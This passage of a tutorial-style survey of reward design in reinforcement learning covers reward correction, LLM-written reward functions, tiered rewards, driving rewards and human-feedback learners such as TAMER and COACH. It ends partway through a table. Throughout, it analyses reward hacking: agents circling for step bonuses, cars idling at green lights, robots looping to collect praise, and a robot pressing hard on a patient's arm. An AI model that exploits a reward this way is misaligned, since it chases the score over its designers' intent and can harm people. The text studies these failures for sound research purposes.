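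A robot that plans for the worst will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer instead. The method also works only if the candidate rewards include the true reward or something close to it.

The thirty experts' errors help show where inverse reward design would work. P23's reward led to the right behaviour in one layout and the wrong behaviour in another, which is the kind of problem the method addresses, and Booth and colleagues cite such cases in its support. But if P25's reward makes the agent drink forever in the layout where P25 tested it, the robot will infer that P25 probably likes agents that drink forever. The model allows for random errors by designers, but scoring states by how good they are is a systematic error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such errors for later work.

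### Correcting a reward, and measuring how well it fits

A person watching an agent can often see that something is wrong without knowing what the reward should have been. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses this kind of feedback. The method trains an agent for a while, then shows the user the runs that score best under the current reward. The user marks stretches of bad behaviour and indicates what is wrong with them, such as the actions or one feature of the state. The program keeps those elements fixed and varies the rest to produce thousands of similar examples, trains a neural network to recognise them, and subtracts a penalty when the agent behaves that way again.

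In one test, an agent on a five-by-five grid received 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each step forward, but had no penalty for turning on the spot. Walking three or more squares loses more reward than the goal gives, so the agent learned to keep turning. After an average of three marked examples, each showing four turns in a row, it learned to walk to the goal about as well as an agent trained on the correct reward. In a simulated motorway test, where the fault was changing lanes too often, the agent needed an average of 123 examples.

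These penalties deliberately distort the written task, which no potential-based reward could do, so their size matters. On the grid, doubling the penalty from its best setting slowed the correction, possibly because it also penalised good behaviour. The experiments replaced the person with a program that always applied the same rule, so they don't show how well the method works with users who miss things or change their minds.

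Other researchers try to detect a bad reward before training. Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to rank several runs, then compare that ranking with the one the reward produces. Their *trajectory alignment coefficient* is a version of Kendall's correlation. When there are no ties, it is the number of pairs of runs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, all divided by the total number of pairs.

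In the driving example, a completed trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A gamble that ends in a completed trip nine times out of ten and in a crash otherwise has an average return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked under the reward function, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the runs in each pair start from the same situation or the same mix of situations.

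Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. They saw two Hungry Thirsty reward functions at a time and had to choose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranked runs, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" was the task's own score, so the study is better evidence of how hard reward functions are to read than of how the coefficient would handle a real expert's opinions.

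The coefficient also counts all pairs equally. In the driving example, a score of 0.67 suggests that the reward is mostly right, but the one pair it gets wrong determines whether a dangerous car should be on the road. The coefficient can also catch only errors that show up in the sample. It would expose P25's mistake if one of the ranked runs showed an agent that never leaves the water.

### Rewards written by language models

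Designers increasingly ask language models to write reward functions as code, and the results contain some familiar errors. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes one in DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and it learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. At the study's discount rate of 0.99, receiving 0.02 on every step adds up to 2, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. The paper calls this *reward flooding*. The other common error was code that misread the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

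The researchers let the model revise its reward up to three times after short training runs, and warned it about typical faults. The table shows success rates on four of the tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | True reward alone | Reward written in one attempt | Reward after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
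| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

Revision helped a great deal where the agent had to complete several steps in order, but on LavaGap and FourRooms, leaving the reward alone would have worked better. The model had better instructions when revising than on its first attempt, which probably explains part of the gain. In a later comparison, the researchers gave three models the same full description of the environment and the same warnings from the start. The misreadings of the environment disappeared, and none of the six differences between one attempt and several was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

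Larger systems automate the whole trial-and-error loop. They search through candidate reward functions, much as Singh and colleagues did, but a language model proposes what to try next. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a system called Eureka wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The best produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Eureka then asked the language model to improve the best one. The paper also tested 30 refinements to such loops, and only four clearly helped.

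The score such a loop uses to pick the winner limits how good the result can be. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and rated how natural their behaviour looked. On a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then programmed one humanoid to hop facing backwards and another to rock on the spot, and both earned about as much reward. The benchmark's hand-written reward was therefore at fault, and a better search would have found more ways to exploit it. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study was small, with only two raters, but it doesn't take many raters to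 establish that a robot shouldn't hurt the patient.

A fuller description of what the designer wants does not reliably produce a correct reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write rewards for controlling a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and managing traffic. They compared these with known true rewards using the trajectory alignment coefficient. For an insulin reward that put health risks first, the model's code scored 0.16 with no description of the aims, 0.27 with a realistic description and 0.21 with a very detailed one based on the true reward's own code. For a traffic reward that depended only on average speed, the detailed description led to a perfect score. The model seems to have had more trouble balancing several aims than understanding a single one.

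Their alternative calculates the weights of the reward from comparisons between outcomes. Language models first jointly draw up a short list of things to measure, such as the number of critically ill people and the strictness of a lockdown. The program then makes up pairs of outcomes, with totals for a whole run, and prompts for a choice of the better one. When a language model made the choices using the same two descriptions, the insulin reward scored 0.85 and 0.84. The method did worse than direct prompting in one of the traffic tests.

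Comparing totals over a whole run also avoids P25's error, because the person answering judges what the agent accumulates and never assigns a number to a single state. But many of the imagined outcomes could not happen, and the researchers have not yet tested whether people can choose sensibly between them.

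## Simple and complex reward functions compared

A natural response to errors in hand-written rewards is to keep the reward simple, but "simple" can mean at least three things. A reward function can have few terms, it can be sparse, or it can depend only on the current state and action, regardless of what the agent did earlier. Researchers call this last kind a *Markov* reward.

A reward function can be simple in one respect and complex in another. A bonus for every step a robot vacuum spends near its dock has one term but is dense. A bonus for docking after visiting every room has one term and is sparse, but the program that awards it has to record which rooms the robot has visited.

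### What a reward without memory can express

Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, even in tiny environments. In their main example, an agent has two states and two actions, and it should choose each action in exactly one state. For example, a robot might move between a kitchen and a hall with a mop and a vacuum cleaner. The designer wants it to mop one room and vacuum the other, but doesn't mind which room it mops.

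The robot alternates between the rooms whatever it does, so the return of any plan is what it earns in the kitchen plus what it earns in the hall. Compare the two acceptable plans with the two unacceptable ones:

(mop kitchen + vacuum hall) + (vacuum kitchen + mop hall) = (mop kitchen + mop hall) + (vacuum kitchen + vacuum hall)

Both sides contain the same four amounts, so the designer can't pick numbers that make both acceptable plans earn more than both unacceptable ones. Another such task is "always move in the same direction" on an open grid, where going north everywhere or east everywhere is acceptable, but mixing them is not.

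A reward with memory easily solves the cleaning problem by giving the robot 1 whenever it uses a different tool from the one it used in the previous room. In the *Appendix*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards deserve study, but ask whether the state would also have to change. If the designer adds "last tool used" to the state, the reward is Markov again, but the learner has four states instead of two.

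Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by generating random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and a program either found a reward that made exactly those policies best or showed that none existed. In nearly every condition they tried, some tasks had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real designers probably want more coherent things than a random generator produces, so the exact shares matter less than the fact that failures were not rare.

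The program also needs a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will end up may therefore be unable to state the task correctly.

A suitable reward may exist but not be simple. In the grid with a goal and a fire, the researchers made the agent's moves slip sideways 35% of the time and accepted only two extremely cautious policies. Next to the fire, an agent following either policy pushes in a safe direction until a slip carries it onward. The usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, made slightly different policies best. A computed reward with a separate value for each state led a Q-learner to one of the cautious policies.

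### Sorting states into tiers

Zhou and colleagues get a guarantee that holds in every environment by making it weaker. Their tasks have goals to reach, obstacles to avoid and ordinary states, and a run ends at a goal or an obstacle. They only rule out policies that are worse in every respect, and don't try to decide whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% greater risk of hitting an obstacle.

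One policy *dominates* another if, by every deadline, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and the two policies differ somewhere. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, and Zhou and colleagues accept any of these, from the boldest to the most timid. A reward is guaranteed to make a Pareto-optimal policy best if it satisfies

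obstacle reward < W < goal reward, where W = background reward / (1 − γ)

W is the return from wandering in the background for ever. Rearranging the returns of runs that end at step t shows why the rule works:

return for a goal at step t = W + γᵗ × (goal reward − W)

return for an obstacle at step t = W + γᵗ × (obstacle reward − W)

Under the rule, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative, so reaching a goal is always better than wandering and hitting an obstacle is always worse. It is also better to reach a goal sooner or hit an obstacle later. A policy that dominates another therefore has the higher return, so the dominated policy can't be the best one.

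Putting the three rewards in the intuitive order, with lava lowest and the goal highest, isn't enough. The table shows three rewards that Zhou and colleagues tried on a small grid with γ = 0.9.

| Lava | Background | Goal | Wandering for ever (W) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | Pareto-optimal |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Pareto-optimal |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | Dominated |

With the last reward, an agent next to the lava gets a higher return by stepping in (−1.80) than by walking to a goal three moves away (−2.44), counting the square where the agent stands. The first reward narrowly breaks the rule, since −1 is not below −1, but still gives a good policy, which shows that the rule, though sufficient, is not necessary.

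The researchers then drew 1,000 random rewards that had the intuitive order, and 90.5% of them made a dominated policy best. The exact figure is specific to this grid and this way of drawing rewards, but a rough calculation suggests that a high rate is to be expected. At γ = 0.9, the background reward is multiplied by ten in W, so it has to be small to satisfy the rule. If we draw three numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 and put them in order, only about 8% of the triples satisfy it.

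The rule also fixes the staircase example, where a penalty of 0.2 per move made a fall score better than staying in the hallway. Any penalty below about 0.11 per move would have satisfied the rule and kept the fall ranked last.

### More tiers, faster learning and a trap

A designer who knows more about the task can use more tiers, for example one for each subgoal. Each tier's reward must then be lower than the next tier's reward divided by (1 − γ), and no tier's reward may be positive. Zhou and colleagues call the result a ratchet, in which the agent climbs to higher tiers as fast as it can and avoids falling back. The reward is still Markov and requires the designer to choose little beyond the tiers, but it is dense.

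Zhou and colleagues tested the tiered reward on a grid where an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. They compared it with a plain penalty for each step, and with the same penalty plus potential-based shaping that used the tier rewards as the potential. A Q-learner whose estimates started at zero learned fastest with the tiered reward. With shaping, it learned orders of magnitude more slowly than even with the plain penalty because, as in the corridor, the negative potentials rewarded steps that led nowhere. When all the estimates started very high, shaping did much better, but the tiered reward still did better than shaping. The comparison did not include Müller and Kudenko's remedy of adding a constant to the potential, which might have narrowed the gap.

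PPO also learned fastest with a three-tier reward in three grid worlds that the agent saw as images, though in one of them, FourRooms, learning started slowly and varied widely between runs.

Zhou and colleagues connect this speed to work by Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), who found that agents learn fast when the reward produces *action gaps* that are large for the length of the horizon. An action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. In the middle of the original hallway, with a docking bonus of 1, going east is worth 0.73 and going west first is worth 0.59, a gap of 0.14. If γ rises to 0.99, the gap shrinks to 0.02, and a small error in the learner's estimates can send the robot the wrong way. Computing the reward with the largest gaps requires detailed knowledge of the environment, so Zhou and colleagues consider that approach impractical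 and offer tiers instead.

More tiers usually helped further, but in FourRooms, using more than five slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to rounding. Tier rewards grow so quickly that, at γ = 0.99, five tiers can range from 0 to about −5 million, and after scaling to fit between −1 and 0, the upper tiers are almost indistinguishable. However, they ran these experiments at γ = 0.5 to limit this problem, and by their own figures the second-best of nine tiers then has a scaled reward of about −0.004, which a program should have little trouble distinguishing from zero.

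Another possible explanation follows from the rule itself. Suppose the five cells of the corridor are five tiers, with rewards of −111.1, −11.1, −1.1, −0.1 and 0 at γ = 0.9, and a box in front of cell 2 forces the robot to go back through cell 1 to get round it. Staying in cell 2 forever gives a total discounted reward of −111, while a single step in cell 1 gives −111.1, so the best policy is to stay in front of the box.

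This happens with any tiered reward, because the inequality makes one step in a lower tier worse than staying in the current tier forever. Under the guarantee, falling back a tier counts as hitting an obstacle, which is appropriate for lava but not for a detour. In FourRooms, Zhou and colleagues assigned tiers by distance to the goal, ignoring the walls, but the agent has to find gaps in those walls. With more tiers, the route to a gap is more likely to pass through a lower tier. Tiers used as potentials could slow the agent down, but they could not make staying put the best choice.

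### A driving reward that improved with larger batches

Driving is a harder test. Most researchers who train driving programs by reinforcement learning add up several reward terms, because earlier work had found that simple rewards give a learner too little guidance in traffic. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) challenged this practice in *CaRL*, using the driving simulator CARLA.

Their complex reward came from Roach, an earlier driving program. It adds up rewards for matching the speed, position and orientation that hand-written driving rules set at every moment. Their own reward is for progress along the route only, and they reduce it when the car breaks a rule. They trained PPO with each reward and varied the *mini-batch size*, the number of recorded steps PPO averages over for each update to its network. The table gives driving scores (the percentage of the route completed, with deductions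 for infractions) averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch size 256 | Mini-batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex (Roach) | 34 | 2 |
| Simple (CaRL) | 21 | 38 |

At the usual size, the detailed guidance helped, as the earlier researchers had reported. At the larger size, the simple reward worked better. On many routes, agents with the complex reward mostly stood still, which earned them good position and orientation rewards. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps smooths learning, making it easier for agents to settle on behaviour that is better than similar alternatives but far from the best.

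Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. With the simple reward, a batch size of 16,384 and 300 million steps of experience, the score rose to 64. The comparable run with 10 million steps scored 31, less than the 38 in the table, mainly because the researchers had since widened the car's view of the road, which makes learning harder at first. Roach with its original settings scored 22. A rule-based program scored 73, but it had advance information about which hazards would appear.

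The Roach reward also has a loophole. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stopped car collects the full speed reward on every step. In CARLA, lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some agents therefore learned to stay where they were when the light turned green and wait for the next red, which avoided the risk of a collision from driving on. Many agents later stopped doing this, but even the final ones tended to slow down as they approached a green light. In one recording, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up to 5 after passing it.

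The corridor robot had the same problem. Rewarding progress along a route avoids it, because total progress can't exceed 100% of the route and a car earns nothing while it waits at a green light.

### What the comparison isolates

The simple reward is not as simple as its name suggests. At each step it is

progress × penalty factors − final penalty

Six events end the run: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and hardly moving for 90 seconds. Five factors between 0 and 1 reduce the reward for progress when the car leaves its lanes, strays from the centre of its lane, speeds, comes close to a collision or drives uncomfortably, and discomfort alone has six thresholds.

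The reward is not sparse either, since the car receives some for nearly every metre. It also isn't Markov in what the car can observe, because a penalty for discomfort or a near-collision lasts for 500 simulator steps, about 50 seconds in training, and Jaeger and colleagues give the time remaining only to the critic, not to the driving network.

Jaeger and colleagues say that their reward specifies "what to do, not how to do it". That is true of the progress term. But Knox and colleagues class staying in one's lane as a means, so the penalty for leaving the lane centre does specify how to drive. Jaeger and colleagues included the penalty because, without it, the car drove as if lane markings didn't exist.

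The two rewards differ in much more than length. Roach's reward compares the car with hand-written driving rules and adds its terms together. The simple reward doesn't use such rules, and it multiplies its terms, so a stationary car earns nothing however well it is positioned. The table shows that the simple reward worked better with large batches than Roach's did, but not which of the differences between them was responsible.

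Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the problem is the trap rather than the number of terms. On another simulator, nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues tried a reward that *added* terms for comfort, speed and safe distances to the one for progress, weighted as in the benchmark's score. This raised the result in reactive traffic from 90.6 to 93.1, although they also doubled the training data. In preliminary tests on CARLA, the same kind of reward did worse because the agents got stuck not driving. Cars in nuPlan start at the speed of the recorded human driver, so an agent can't begin by standing still.

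The simple reward needed an extra term on nuPlan, where simulations last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. The researchers therefore added a constant bonus for every step survived, which makes up 60% of the total reward available.

Jaeger and colleagues keep the final penalty for a collision small, at 1 against 100 for a whole route, so that it doesn't discourage an unskilled learner from driving. As a result, a car that drives perfectly and then crashes halfway collects 49 before discounting, while a car that never moves collects 0. Knox and colleagues found the same error, a higher reward for crashing than for staying still, in seven of nine published rewards.

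The error doesn't change which policy is best as long as the car can complete the route safely, but it ranks the policies below it in the wrong order. Discounting further weakens the deterrent against crashing. On a one-kilometre training route, at the trained car's average speed, a crash forfeits only about 4.6 points of discounted future progress, plus the penalty of 1. A concern about efficacy has therefore determined how much collisions count in the task as written.

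### Does more computing power favour simpler rewards?

Jaeger and colleagues argue that trade-offs between reward terms prevent training from scaling up. Their table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the larger batch didn't use more computing power. They collected four times as many steps before each round of learning but kept the number of updates per pass the same, so the network received about a quarter as many updates for the same total experience. When training ended, the agents with the complex reward had just begun to accelerate and hadn't yet learned to steer, so they may have been slow rather than permanently stuck. Agents with the simple reward improved under the same restriction, so the contrast is real. But the simple reward's rise to 64 has no counterpart with the complex reward, and these runs don't show how the complex reward would have done with 300 million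 steps.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) compared simple and complex rewards at a much larger scale. They trained two identical networks by *self-play*, in which copies of one program control all the cars, for 100 billion steps each. The simple reward covered reaching the destination, collisions and leaving the road. The complex one added comfort, lane alignment and several other terms. It also raised the basic penalties for collisions and for leaving the road from 0.5 to 3, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of terms either.

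Both networks rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but both did much worse among cars that followed a standard rule-based traffic model. With the simple reward, the collision rate was about ten times as high in rule-based traffic as among copies, and it didn't improve steadily over training. With the complex reward, the gap was wider. More training didn't fix the problem for either network. The likely cause is the traffic they trained with, which choosing one reward over the other would not have changed.

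The simple reward led to clearly poorer driving quality. On a set of 1,000 difficult situations with rule-based traffic, the network reached its destination 80% of the time, against 25% for a cautious rule-based planner. But it scored only 28 out of 100 for comfort and 69 for lane alignment, while the planner scored 91 and 96. The reward did not include smoothness, so even 100 billion steps of practice gave the network no incentive to drive smoothly.

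Distelzweig and colleagues dealt with this outside the reward. In their combined system, the rule-based planner drives whenever it can find an acceptable plan. When it can't, the system simulates the network's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the one that scores best on safety, progress, comfort and lane keeping. The combined system scored 57 overall, compared with 45 for the network alone and 24 for the planner alone in the same situations. Someone still had to define good driving, but as with PIES, the learner's reward was unchanged.

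Complex rewards have also worked at very large scale. GigaFlow, another driving program, trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Its reward added up many terms, whose weights changed at random between runs so that the network learned a range of driving styles. Jaeger and colleagues report that it scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, slightly above their own best result of 93.1, which also came from a reward that adds up several terms.

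The evidence therefore better supports the claim that a learner with more experience depends less on hints about how to behave. It does not establish the broader claim that more computing power favours simpler rewards. The simple driving reward did worse than the complex one at the usual batch size but better at the larger size, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis's bird stopped needing its novelty bonus once it could plan eight moves ahead. Developers who train language models only on the correctness of final answers are relying on a similar assumption. But a learner can't find out from experience about an outcome that the reward leaves out.

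Whether a designer can drop a reward term depends on the term, as an experiment by Distelzweig and colleagues suggests. They trained one driving network to take its reward weights as an input, so that they could change a single weight after training and observe the effect. When they cut the weight on lane alignment to about a fiftieth of its original value, the car kept to its lanes as well as before, apparently because the other terms already required it. When they set the weight on comfort to zero, violations of the comfort limits rose from 0.6 to 5.1 per drive.

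## Praise and correction from human trainers

A designer who writes a reward function has to foresee what the agent might do, whereas a trainer who watches the agent can react to what it does, pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad". Such praise is an *encouragement signal* because it rewards behaviour the trainer thinks is helpful, not only the final outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) class it as evaluative feedback, distinct from guidance, which suggests the next action, and corrective feedback, which indicates what the agent should have done. "Good" and "bad" carry less information than either, so the learner needs a rule for interpreting them.

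Suppose the corridor robot steps from cell 1 to cell 2 and its trainer presses "good". There are at least four ways to interpret this feedback.

| Reading | What the press means | Learner built on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | The robot has earned a point and should try to collect more | An ordinary learner, with feedback added to the reward |
| A judgement | Stepping forward from cell 1 is a good action | TAMER |
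| A comparison | This was better than what the robot usually does in cell 1 | COACH |
| A message | Forward is the right action in cell 1 | Policy shaping |

After one press, all four make the robot more likely to step forward from cell 1, but after a hundred presses they can lead to very different behaviour, because only the first gives the robot a reason to seek more praise.

### Praise as a reward to collect

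The simplest method converts "good" and "bad" into positive and negative numbers and adds them to the true reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, tested a version with the rule

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B(s, a) × H(s, a)

Here R is the true reward, H is the trainer's numerical feedback, and B is a weight that grows when the trainer comments on that action and shrinks otherwise. An ordinary learner then maximises the return under R′.

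In the corridor, let docking pay 1, and keep the weight B fixed at 1. The trainer gives +1 for every step forward, including the last, but gives −1 for only every second step back. Docking from cell 3 is then worth 2. Stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 2 for ever is worth, on average,

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount rate γ | Dock from cell 3 | Step back and forth for ever |
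|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 24.62 |

The trainer never praised a step in the wrong direction, yet a far-sighted robot does best by never docking, because it can keep stepping back and earning praise for moving forward again. At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to press "good" 24 times when the robot docks to make docking worthwhile. Scolding every step back would also remove the loop. A programmed bonus for progress has the same problem, but a designer can correct a formula once, whereas a trainer would have to keep praise and scolding in balance along every route the robot might repeat.

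Human trainers give more praise than correction. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined records of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive the Mountain Car up its hill. All but one gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the exception gave equal amounts. The trainers of the eight Tetris programs that could not clear ten lines a game still gave mostly praise.

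Knox and Stone then measured the effect on far-sighted learners. They recruited people online to train a simulated robot on a 30-square grid, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key to give feedback of +1 and another to give −1. A program learned to predict the trainer's feedback for each action, treated the predictions as rewards, and recalculated the best plan about 40 times per move. The robot was therefore always close to the best policy for the feedback it had received, so its failures were not due to slow learning.

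Only the discount rate differed between groups, and robots succeeded less often as it rose. Robots with a discount rate of 0 reached the goal the full five times significantly more often than those with 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). The groups had only seven to ten trainers each, but the feedback shows why robots failed. In 35 of the 42 cases, the predicted feedback contained a loop with a positive total. Even among trainers who gave mostly negative feedback, half had created such a loop. At each discount rate, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any that reached it.

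Some trainers adapted by punishing more. With discount rates of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked". This makes the learner harder to teach, but it also means the bias towards praise is not fixed.

### Removing the end of the task

A robot that collects praise avoids the goal because reaching it ends the praise. Knox and Stone removed this incentive by returning the robot to the start whenever it reached the goal and letting it learn as if the task never ended. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, a robot that repeatedly walks to the dock now earns at least 1 on every step, for a discounted total of at least 10, compared with 2.11 for hovering.

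This worked in a second experiment with about 20 trainers per group. Success no longer depended much on the discount rate, except that it was lower at 1, a setting designers normally avoid for endless tasks. Far-sighted robots also adapted better when the researchers blocked the usual route after training. Of the 19 successful robots with a discount rate of 0.99, 9 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower rates.

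The repair requires a learner that can plan well everywhere. Knox and Stone also tried one that mostly updated its estimates for squares near its current position, as many common methods do. The median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They again attribute this to the surplus of praise, which raised the estimates for familiar squares while unvisited squares kept their starting estimates of zero, so the robot stayed where it had already been.

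### TAMER: praise as a judgement of the last action

A learner with a discount rate of zero can't be drawn into a loop, because it ignores all later feedback. This is the principle of TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008. TAMER learns to predict the feedback for each action and then picks the action with the highest prediction. If it keeps its predictions P in a table, the update after feedback f is

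P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[f − P(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate. The Q-learning update also includes the estimate for the next state, which is how praise further along a route makes earlier steps look better. TAMER leaves it out. In cell 3, its prediction for stepping forward approaches 1 and its prediction for stepping back averages −0.5, so the robot docks, however much praise it could have collected by hovering.

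TAMER also has to estimate which action the trainer was responding to. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event, and by then a fast robot has taken several more actions. TAMER therefore divides the feedback from each press among recent actions, according to how likely it is that each one prompted the press.

Because TAMER is short-sighted, the trainer has to teach it every step. A reward of 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere would fully specify the task for a far-sighted learner, but it would teach TAMER only the last move. The trainer can specify a policy this way but can't specify a goal and leave the robot to find the route.

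Praise can also backfire when it is weaker than the agent predicted. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, because the trainer taught the robot to stay still with rapid bursts of presses. The robot correctly stays still, and the trainer gives a single approving press. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for staying still falls from 4 to 2.5, so the robot moves forward next.

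MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues produced this failure on a real wheeled robot in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They trained it to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both, it stayed still as intended. They rewarded it once, and it drove forward, because TAMER lowers its estimate of an action when the praise is less than it predicted.

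### COACH: praise as a comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a different reading, in which feedback tells the learner how an action compares with its current behaviour. The corresponding quantity in reinforcement learning is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the return from following the current policy from s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), changes as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues describe, in general terms, an agent that can choose between a bad, a middling and a good action. Suppose these are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent nearly always picks the bad action, the middling one has an advantage of about 0.5 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always picks the good action, the middling one has an advantage of about −0.5 and deserves criticism.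 When the agent always picks the good action, that action's advantage is zero, so the trainer can stop praising it.

Their learner, COACH (short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), adjusts the policy directly. After feedback f for action a in state s, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action and ∇ gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises that probability fastest. "Good" makes the action more likely, "bad" makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. With a table of preferences and the learning rate of 0.05 that the researchers used in simulation, one "good" for stepping forward raises its probability from 50% to about 51%. A second, weaker "good" raises it further, so the wheeled robot's mistake can't occur.

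If the feedback equals the advantage, these changes raise the task's return on average. The V(s) in the formula cancels out on average, as potentials do in policy-gradient methods. But real trainers can't calculate an advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applies COACH to neural networks, limits feedback to −1, 0 and 1, so it gives little more than the direction of each adjustment.

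MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on a small grid, using three kinds of simulated feedback. The agent had to reach the far corner without crossing the six squares in between. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor at first, reasonable when feedback also reached earlier actions |
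| The same, and +1 for each correct move | Failed | Slightly the best | Good |
| The advantage of each action | Struggled, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for. Q-learning failed in the second row because of the same kind of loop as in the corridor. With a discount rate of 0.99, alternating between a correct move and a neutral one was worth about 50, while the nine-move route to the goal was worth at most 14.

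On the wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of them. The trainer was one of the researchers and reduced praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH. The result therefore shows what a skilled trainer can do with COACH, not how well it would work for the public.

COACH can also revert to collecting praise. It keeps a fading record of recent actions so that a trainer can reward them all with one press. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, point out that COACH does not discount later feedback and can therefore settle on a worse policy. Their variant applies the discount and credits every earlier action in a run. They proved that it converges whether the trainer reports rewards, advantages, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one.

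In the last case, the proof assumes that the correct policy earns 1 on every step forever. That assumption fails in the corridor because the run ends at the dock. At γ = 0.9, docking from cell 3 earns 1, while stepping back and forth earns 4.74. A learner that adds up "correct" marks can therefore earn more by repeatedly making and undoing a mistake than by finishing the job, even if the trainer marks every step accurately.

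### Policy shaping: praise as evidence about the right action

Griffith and colleagues treat each press as evidence about which action the trainer believes to be right. Suppose the trainer's feedback is correct with probability C, independently each time. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a right action is

Cᐞ / (Cᐞ + (1 − C)ᐞ), where ᐞ stands for the power Δ

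With C = 0.8, the probability that an action is right is 80% after one "right", 94% after two and 98% after three. If only one action can be right, a "wrong" for one action also counts in favour of the others. One "right" for stepping forward and one "wrong" for stepping back therefore give a 94% probability that the robot should step forward.

The robot also learns from the true reward, which gives a second set of probabilities. Policy shaping multiplies the two sets and rescales the result to sum to 1. If experience alone gives stepping forward a 30% chance of being the better action, combining it with the 94% from the trainer's feedback gives 87%. Praise is never added to the return, so repeated praise for a step raises the probability that it is the better action but adds no reward for repeating it.

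The researchers tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A simulated trainer gave either correct feedback on every action or feedback on half of the actions with 80% accuracy. The table shows the gain in total reward over a learner without a trainer, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Use of the feedback | Pac-Man, perfect trainer | Frogger, perfect trainer | Pac-Man, imperfect trainer | Frogger, imperfect trainer |
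|---|---|---|---|---|
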